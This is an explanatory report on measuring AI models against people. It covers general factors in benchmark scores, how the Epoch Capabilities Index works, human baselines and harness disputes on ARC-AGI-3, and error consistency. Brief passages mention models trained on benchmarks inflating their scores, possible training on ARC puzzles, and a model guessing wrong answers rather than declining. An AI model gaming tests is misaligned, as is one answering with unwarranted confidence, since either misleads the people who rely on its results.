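| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

The last figure comes from principal component analysis, so it isn't directly comparable with the others or with the 40–50% for people.

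### Why the resemblance can mislead

Newer models are usually better than older ones at almost everything. This alone can produce a general factor, as four imaginary models show.

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at translation. But across all four models the two scores correlate at 0.95, and the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variation. A study of people that mixed toddlers with adults would have the same problem, because even height would correlate strongly with vocabulary.

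Krakauer accounted for this by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variation, so release dates explain only part of the pattern. But models released on the same day can differ greatly in size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values learned in training. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks.

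Krakauer also argues that the general factor is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The second figure is very weak evidence of this, because the first component would typically capture about 60% even if four models had completely unrelated scores on four tests. Krakauer concedes that a sample of four can't confirm a second factor.

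Even a real general factor would not show that the models had reached human level. Ilić and Gignac point out that general intelligence in the psychologists' sense exists at every level of ability, and that researchers could define AGI the same way, by whether scores correlate. By that definition, even a group of very weak models could have general intelligence. They prefer the term "artificial general ability", partly because they aren't sure whether the models are showing intelligence or only what they have learned.

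The factor also doesn't show that a model is equally good at everything. Correlations don't depend on averages, so if every model lost 10 points on every spatial test, the general factor would stay the same. A test on which every model scores zero can't contribute to the factor, because the scores don't vary. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and a factor analysis of models like these would miss that weakness.

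The factor describes differences between models, not how any one of them is built. Similarly, laptops with faster processors tend to have more memory and better screens because manufacturers put all three in their expensive machines, and no single part inside the laptop causes the pattern.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, publishes a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for each of more than 100 models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Hardly any two models have been tested on the same set of benchmarks, so a simple average wouldn't work. Developers rarely run new models on benchmarks that have become too easy, and few people test old models on new benchmarks.

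The index gets round this by estimating the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

which is the item response model applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model should score 50%), and α is the benchmark's slope.

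Models that have never been tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale. As a simplified example, suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1.

1. An old model scores 50% on X, so its capability equals the difficulty of X.
2. The old model scores only 27% on Y. By the formula, Y is 10 points more difficult than X.
3. A middle model scores 50% on Y, so it is 10 points more capable than the old one.
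4. A new model has never taken X, but scores 73% on Y. It is therefore 10 points above the middle model and 20 above the old one, and should score about 88% on X.

Real scores don't fit together this neatly. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and gives a range of plausible values for each model. It uses only benchmark scores, not a model's size, date or developer. Each model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near the top or bottom are weak evidence of how capable it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach in more detail. Google DeepMind funded that paper and helped write it, although Epoch AI runs the index independently.

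The formula doesn't determine the zero or the size of a point, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. How much a point changes a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

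Epoch AI says that a 10-point step should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do for IQ. A different curve in the formula could stretch one part of the scale and compress another without changing the order of the models. The ranking is therefore better supported than any claim that progress has doubled in speed.

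In a November 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose faster after GPT-5, gaining 24 points in 15 months. Small gaps between models mean little because the scores are uncertain. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5, with a plausible range of 159.3 to 165.8 that includes several rivals' scores. Scores also shift slightly as Epoch AI adds new results.

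The index includes only models' scores, so it ranks models against one another but not against people. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is far above GPT-5's, but it doesn't show whether the model is above or below a typical adult or an expert. Adding people would be difficult because a single scale requires the same benchmarks to be hard for both people and machines. For most people, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is harder than finding their way round an unfamiliar building, but for many machines the building is harder.

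The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, such as inflated scores for models trained to do well on them. A specialised model may score poorly even if it excels in its own field.

### What the main factor leaves out

If one number described models completely, removing the main factor from their scores would leave only noise. Krakauer removed it from scores on the five main benchmarks and found that two pairs were still positively correlated: competition mathematics with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic problems with short programming tasks. Most other pairs were now negatively correlated, which Krakauer interprets as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one.

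The negative correlations result mostly from arithmetic. The five tests have almost equal weight in the first component, so once that component is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above zero on some tests must be below zero on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two positive correlations are more interesting, but each is between tests of similar difficulty, which might be all those tests have in common.

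Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from late 2025, found a second component in the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant but easy to interpret. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component, which Epoch AI called "Claudiness", were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. The remaining components were no larger than random data would produce, so the variation outside the first component doesn't mean that half of a model's ability is specialised.

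The correlations between benchmarks are consistent with one large dimension and some smaller ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. It warns that benchmarks run on both very old and very new models tend to correlate more strongly.

The choice of benchmarks determines which dimensions an analysis can find. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, applied an item response model that allows for several abilities to 100 AI models and more than 34,000 questions. Six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning and ten tested safety, for example whether a model refuses to help with a crime. The analysis did not use these labels, but the two main dimensions it found matched general reasoning and safety.

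A model's reasoning score was a poor predictor of its safety. This isn't strong evidence against a single dimension of ability, because refusing a harmful request is a tendency rather than an ability. All six reasoning benchmarks were correlated with the same dimension, but to different degrees. The correlation was 0.97 for MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and 0.67 for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The dimension therefore accounts for 94% of the variation in models' scores on MMLU-Pro and 45% on MuSR (the squares of the correlations). Ai2 cautions that other benchmarks could reveal other dimensions, and that none of the models was newer than March 2025.

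A total score can also hide how a model handles questions it can't answer correctly. In the autumn of 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guessed on such questions instead of declining to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. If two models with these rates each got 60 questions out of 100 right, the first would also give about 24 wrong answers and the second about four. Their accuracy would be the same, but more than a quarter of the first model's answers would be wrong, compared with one in 16 of the second's. Anyone who couldn't check the answers would be much better off with the second model.

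The leading models tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis's index at comparable settings, but the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems and still struggle to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, but most benchmarks don't test the ability to infer what a user wants, because their questions state exactly what to do.

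### One ability, or many improved together?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Spearman and Thomson had a similar dispute about human intelligence, but with AI, developers' budgets are a new possible cause of the correlations between test scores.

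There is evidence for both. Early language models learned only to predict ordinary text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks they had not been trained for, as one would expect in the deep world. But Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues found in 2023 that models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50), so a change that improves one ability may harm another.

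Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, but it isn't decisive, because training on one industry's tasks might improve a model's work in others.

The difference matters when using the ECI to predict how a model will do at something new. In the deep world, a model with a high score should do well at a task that no developer has prepared it for, whereas in the contingent world it might fail. Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark that isn't in the training data follow the general factor. Such a benchmark is hard to choose because outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on, and so can't tell which tasks are unusual for them.

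## Which people, and which test conditions, make a comparison fair?

The Epoch Capabilities Index ranks models only against one another. Comparing a model with people requires a human baseline, and the result depends on which people take the test. A model that translates Finnish contracts better than 99% of the world's adults could still be worse than every professional translator of Finnish, because hardly any adults know the language.

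The comparison also depends on how researchers summarise the human results. For *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies between distant subjects, 80 undergraduates recruited online gave 1,659 answers. The students averaged 69%, or 58% when typing mistakes counted as errors, but for 96% of the tasks at least two students gave the right answer. A model that scored 80% would therefore do better than the average student but worse than the students as a group.

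The "at least two" figure also rises with the number of people who try each task, even if they are no better at it. If each person has a 40% chance of solving a task, two people will both solve it 16% of the time, but if ten people try it, at least two will solve it 95% of the time.

*VISTA* (2026), a study of a harness that helps models reason about images, compares models with the human results from three benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own sample of people and its own definition of a human score.

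| Benchmark | People tested | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Nearly 500 members of the public | The middle player among those who finished a level |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited through Prolific | The median score, set to 100 |
| BabyVision | 16 adults with a degree | Average accuracy, about 92% on the questions used |

A model that beat all three would have outperformed a typical Prolific participant, a typical successful player and the average of a few graduates. Only the Prolific participant is close to what most people would mean by an average person, though people on Prolific have chosen to take tests online.

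Most samples also come from a few cultures. In 2008 the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett found that 96% of the participants in studies from leading psychology journals lived in Western industrialised countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. AI researchers often recruit from the same groups. DeepMind's proposed sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would cover a wider range of schooling, but it could still come from a single country.

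In 2025 Kevin Wei and co-authors reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims that a model outperforms people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what developers should disclose: how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers also have to justify any summary figure for human performance that is neither an average nor the measure they used for the model.

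### Intelligence as efficient learning

ARC-AGI-3 has an unusually large and well-documented human study, and its results show how much the choice of people and test conditions matters. The test is based on the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that general intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, and that skill at a particular task is poor evidence of it. If two people play chess equally well, but one needed 50 games to reach that level and the other 5,000, the first is more intelligent in this sense, other things being equal.

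Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The first two tests were sets of static puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, it built 135 small games, which its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes.

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and has a few keys, and in some games can also click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a game called ls20, for example, the player has to work out how to move around a map, how to change a symbol, and that the right symbol has to reach another object. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied instead on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide. Each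 game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and in later ones the player has to combine what they have learned.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private and uses half of them to score commercial models. It doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress, since anyone can prepare for them. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human players' moves.

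### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the machine took to finish it, then

level score = (h / a)².

If the baseline is 20 actions and the machine takes 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25%. A level the machine doesn't finish scores 0. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the machine can take any amount of time between moves without lowering its score.

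Later levels have more weight. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose a machine matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and fails the sixth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21 = 54%.

A machine that beats the baseline can score slightly above 100% on a level, which can offset a weaker level, but no game score can exceed 100%. The total score is the average over all games.

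ARC Prize squares the ratio to separate near-human play from a blind search that eventually finds the answer. The forum post *momom2's shortform* objects that there is no good reason to penalise below-human performance this heavily. Squaring does make a gap look larger, since a machine half as efficient as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. But it can't explain why the best models scored under 1% when the test came out. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, and a level finished at that limit still scores 4%. A model that finished every level as slowly as the rules allow would therefore have scored 4% overall, so the models must have left most levels unfinished.

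The cut-off may lower a slow learner's score more than ARC Prize suggests. The foundation calls the effect negligible because a level finished after the limit would add almost nothing. But the levels have to be played in order, so a machine stopped on level two also loses any chance to do well on levels three to six.

### What "100% solvable" means

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people (the foundation's paper gives 486). ARC Prize tested members of the public with varied ages, jobs and levels of education in person in San Francisco. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants got about $130 for attending plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at each game.

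About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, and the designers revised or dropped the rest. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and ended up with 135. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how it chose them. A game that only one adult in ten could finish would still have had about a 26% chance of being kept if ten people tried it.

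ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public games. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were complete solutions. The private games are harder, so their rate was probably lower.

However, some of the people who failed could probably have succeeded. Half of the unsuccessful attempts in the wider study lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20. Players earned only $5 for each additional game they solved, and there was always a new one to try. ARC Prize excluded some sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. The 42% measures performance under these conditions, and people's competence may well be higher.

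### Which player sets the baseline

At launch, the second-best player set the human baseline for each level. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It had found a level where players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and that choice determined whether they could still finish in the fewest actions. A lucky player could therefore set a baseline that equally good players who chose differently could not meet.

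The median includes only the people who finished the level. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 15, 20, 30 and 50 actions. The second-best player took 20. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle results, so the new baseline is 30.

| Machine's actions | Score with the second-best player as baseline | Score with the median finisher as baseline |
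|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | more than 100% |
| 30 | 44% | 100% |
| 40 | 25% | 56% |
| 60 | 11% | 25% |

A machine that takes 30 actions now gets full marks for the level, although only three of the ten people did as well. The six who never finished have no effect on the baseline. Ranking them below everyone who finished would make the median player someone who failed.

In practice, the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, less than in this example. One reason is that it has no effect on a level that only two or three people finished, because the second-best player is the baseline under both rules. This must be true of the last level of bp35, where the baseline is the slower of two people.

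A score of 100% therefore represents a typical successful player, who does much better than a typical player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The forum critic's rough estimate is 40–80%. OpenAI would benefit from a low figure, but 48% is plausible because people finished only 42% of the games they tried.

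The critic calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" close to "p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. That is too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules, and a gap between 1% and 48% would still have been enormous. But the headline compared one model with the combined successes of a panel. The same problem affects ARC-AGI-2. The foundation's paper says that tests with more than 400 people ensured that every task was solvable. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that the foundation's website also lists an average human score of 60% but does not make clear which tasks that score covers.

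### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The next table shows scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the provider's harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. The latest scores with the standard harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The other figures come from the foundation's paper and three ARC Prize sources: *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

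| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness (%) | Provider's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

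ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but given the lower standard score it was presumably the provider's.

The models' ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with its provider's harness, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard one. Smaller models still do badly. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored only 2.8% in October, although it scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, about equal to the human average listed for that test.

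OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the new model's 99.9% in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote explaining that Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the benchmark supports a comparison of 62.7% with 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage left out the caveat. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still an eightfold increase in two months.

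Even a score of 62.7% may be higher than the average person's. If the average tester scored 48% on the easier public games, the average on the private games was probably no higher. ARC Prize could settle this by publishing average human scores for the private games, without revealing the games.

### What the standard harness threw away

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game, did so badly at simple puzzles. It found two causes in the harness. First, the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Second, once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part, so Sol also lost its earliest moves and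 notes.

OpenAI then ran the same model with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

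OpenAI chose the settings, ran the test and stood to profit from a better score, so an independent check was important. ARC Prize provided one in September by running Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
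| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost perfectly at any effort setting when the harness preserved its reasoning. In the standard harness, which discards that reasoning, more effort usually helped but never came close to making up the difference, though Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

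The standard harness thus tests a model's note-taking as well as its ability to learn a game. ARC Prize noticed that Astra was unusually good at note-taking. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what they did and which moves it planned next. Like the models that could play Hangman only with private notes, it did much better when it didn't have to fit everything it needed into a visible record.

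### The argument over harnesses

One reason for ARC Prize's strict rule is that if engineers study a game and write software to help a model play it, part of the score reflects the engineers' intelligence. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet also argues that ordinary people can handle the games without special instructions or tools, so a true AGI shouldn't need them either.

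ARC Prize also had some evidence from harnesses that researchers built while looking at only three public games, which it then tried on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. This is a poor example, because the researchers hadn't studied tr87 either, and the harness did carry over to it. The other game, bp35, was also one of the hardest for people.

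A harness written for these games also differs from a general setting that lets a model remember its own reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He would still rule out anything made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he considered general-purpose settings fair if all customers can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that models would be harder to compare because companies would be using different settings.

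ARC Prize now reports both figures because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under one minimal set of rules, while the provider's harness shows how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. The foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

The provider's harness is the better of the two for a comparison with people. A person playing ls20 remembers what they were thinking from one move to the next. Someone who forgot every thought after each move, and had only a few notes, would probably play badly too, and we wouldn't conclude that they were slow to learn.

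### Memory, tools, time and money

Neither harness gives a model the same conditions as the people in San Francisco, who could remember their thoughts but had no scratch pad. In the standard harness, a model has a scratch pad but no other memory of its thoughts. In the provider's harness, it keeps its reasoning and gets a summary when the record becomes too long. That is more like human memory, except that the text it keeps is exact.

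People also saw a coloured picture, while the model received the 4,096 squares of each grid as text. ARC Prize argues that this format isn't what holds models back, because Opus 4.6 solved a game from the same input when given a good enough harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning in these games. Firestone suggests trying to give people a machine's limits, so a helpful control would be to have some people play from rows of numbers. If they did much worse than people who saw the picture, the format would be a handicap, at least for people.

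Practice is harder to equalise. ARC Prize's participants tried about nine games in a session, so by the last one they knew that the first level would be easy and that they had to find the goal themselves. Many had presumably played video games before. A model's training data includes a great deal about video games, and its developer may also have trained it on similar games, which outsiders usually can't check. ARC Prize had already found signs of such training on its older puzzles when Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number code for the colours in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the name of the test. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

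Tools make a larger difference. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run programs. In a maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrols' movements. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, and doesn't compare them with the human results because the people had no computer. Such a comparison would be fair only if the people could use a computer too, and then it would matter whether they could program.

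People had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30, while a commercial model could think for as long as its settings allowed. By contrast, programs in ARC Prize's public contest have to run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. Faisal reports that the winner scored 72.56%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, but the contest used a different set of private games, and its entrants built their systems for this test.

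The lack of a time limit matters because ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. With its provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. This is strong evidence that it can learn these games from less experience than people need. But people had little reason to save actions. They earned $5 for solving a game, however many actions it took, and they were short of time, so it often made more sense to try a key than to think first. Astra could think at length before every action. If ARC Prize had paid people for using fewer actions and given them an hour per game, the baseline would probably have been harder to beat.

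Some of that extra thinking shows up in the cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. At the public games' success rate of 42%, that comes to around $35 per solved game, a tenth of Astra's cost. ARC Prize notes that most of the fee pays for people's time, and that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. The right figure depends on the purpose, since an employer cares about wages and fees, while energy use is closer to a measure of how efficiently brains and computers work. The result also varies by test. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, while ARC Prize had paid people $5 per task plus a fee for turning up.

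Which conditions are fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. To learn whether a machine could replace a person at some task, researchers should give both the software, notes and other resources they would normally have at work, and report the cost. To learn which picks up a new game from less experience, it makes more sense to remove outside help but leave both with their own memory and enough time. ARC Prize's test with the provider's harness comes fairly close to meeting these last conditions, apart from the time limit.

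### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance and agrees that it has reached human parity by the test's own measure. But the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. When the foundation launched the test, it said that a full score would not prove AGI.

This position is consistent with Chollet's earlier argument, though it may look like a change of standard. In March he said that a true AGI would be able to solve the games, because ordinary people can. A system could solve them without being an AGI, just as someone who can park may still be a bad driver. The low scores in March were evidence that models lacked an ability that AGI requires. The high scores in September removed that evidence, but left open whether models lack other required abilities.

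The games don't test many abilities. Each game has fixed rules, a definite goal and a small set of possible moves, and none takes a person more than half an hour. Many real problems have no clear goal, change while someone is working on them and involve other people. ARC Prize's definition of AGI refers to any skill that a person can acquire, and 135 games of one type are a tiny sample of those. The test also counts the actions a model takes in a new game, but not the enormous amount of text and practice the model needed before it could play. Someone who takes Chollet's idea of efficiency seriously might want to count that preparation too, although people also arrive with years of experience and whatever evolution has given them.

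ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the foundation calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Choosing people for the human baseline will be harder. Two out of ten members of the public can finish most small puzzle games, but far fewer may be able to invent something new in a 90-minute session. If ARC Prize tests inventors and scientists instead, a score of 100% will represent a much higher human level than in ARC-AGI-3.

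## Do machines answer, and err, as people do?

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means a machine finished the games about as efficiently as a typical successful player, but the two may have got stuck in different places, just as two pupils with the same mark can miss different questions. A Turing test reveals such a difference only if the interrogator notices it. Comparing the answers item by item, especially the wrong ones, is more precise.

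### Agreement beyond chance

Two good test-takers agree on most items simply because both are usually right. Suppose a person and a machine each get 80% of a test right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. Error consistency measures how far their agreement exceeds this level:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

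An error consistency of 0 means that two test-takers agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they fail exactly the same items. If each answers 80% of the items correctly, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 90%, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. On a test of 100 items, each would make 20 mistakes, and they would share 15 of them, compared with four by chance.

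*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced the measure for comparing people with machines, adapting a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree. The measure depends only on whether each answer is right. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a machine mistakes it for a chair, the measure counts this as agreement because both are wrong.

High error consistency doesn't prove that two systems work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods of sorting a list that always produce the same result by different steps. Low error consistency is better evidence of a difference, but only if the two systems are similarly accurate. A machine that gets 95% right and a person who gets 75% right must disagree on at least 20% of the items, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.27.

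### Mistakes about pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks had the most trouble matching people on a set of pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

| Pair compared | Error consistency |
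|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 (a standard network) and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S (a network modelled on the primate visual system) and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.71 |

CORnet-S scored highest on a benchmark for resembling the primate brain, but it made almost the same mistakes as an ordinary network. Networks that scored better on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, made mistakes that were more like people's on silhouettes, but not on these pictures or on line drawings.

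Later vision models come closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45. But rankings of individual models are unreliable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated a well-known comparison from 2021. It confirmed that people agreed more with one another than with the models, but the margins of error were too wide to distinguish models ranked next to each other.

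In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes and compared the results with existing answers from ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the average error consistency between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four, and the other 30 models typically reached about 78% of the human average. Accuracy doesn't determine error consistency, as Athreya and Malladi argue, but very high accuracy limits it, so some of the 30 may have fallen short partly because they made so few mistakes.

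How closely a model resembled people on silhouettes didn't reliably predict how closely it resembled them on other tasks, such as picking the odd colour out of three. Across four tasks, the correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Anyone claiming that a model "sees like a person" therefore needs to say on which task.

Making a vision model more robust doesn't necessarily make it categorize images more as people do, either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined four models that resist small image changes designed to fool them. With two categories to choose from, the models' choices matched people's about half the time, as expected by chance. The match was no better on images that all ten people had put in the same category.

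### The same effect in a different size

The same things are often hard for language models and people, but to different degrees. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 models with people on classic tests of memory and attention.

| Test result | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when repeating nine digits forwards | 33% | 75% |
| Correct when repeating three digits backwards | 96% | 61% |
| False "match" for an ordinary letter in the N-back task (N = 2) | 7% | 33% |
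| Increase in errors when the cues conflict | 5 points | 37 points |

People and models both do worse on backward digit lists and on conflicting cues, but conflicting cues affect the models about seven times as much. A researcher who only checked whether models "show the human effect" would miss that difference. Averaging the digit tests could also make the two groups look similar, because the models' strength on long forward lists would offset their weakness on short backward ones. The models' forward scores don't measure memory, because the digits remain in their input.

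### CogGym

Wu and colleagues released CogGym, the largest comparison so far, in September 2026. It contains 258 experiments from 100 papers by more than 30 laboratories. The experiments cover everyday judgements, many of which have no right answer. Participants judge, for example, how much a ball caused a machine to turn on, who is to blame for an accident, or what a character in a story knows.

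To match the conditions for people and models, Wu and colleagues used one specification for each experiment, containing its instructions, pictures, questions and response scales. An AI agent drafted each specification, and researchers compared it with the original experiment. Each specification generates both a web page for human participants and a prompt for a model. The researchers then asked each of 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, every question ten times.

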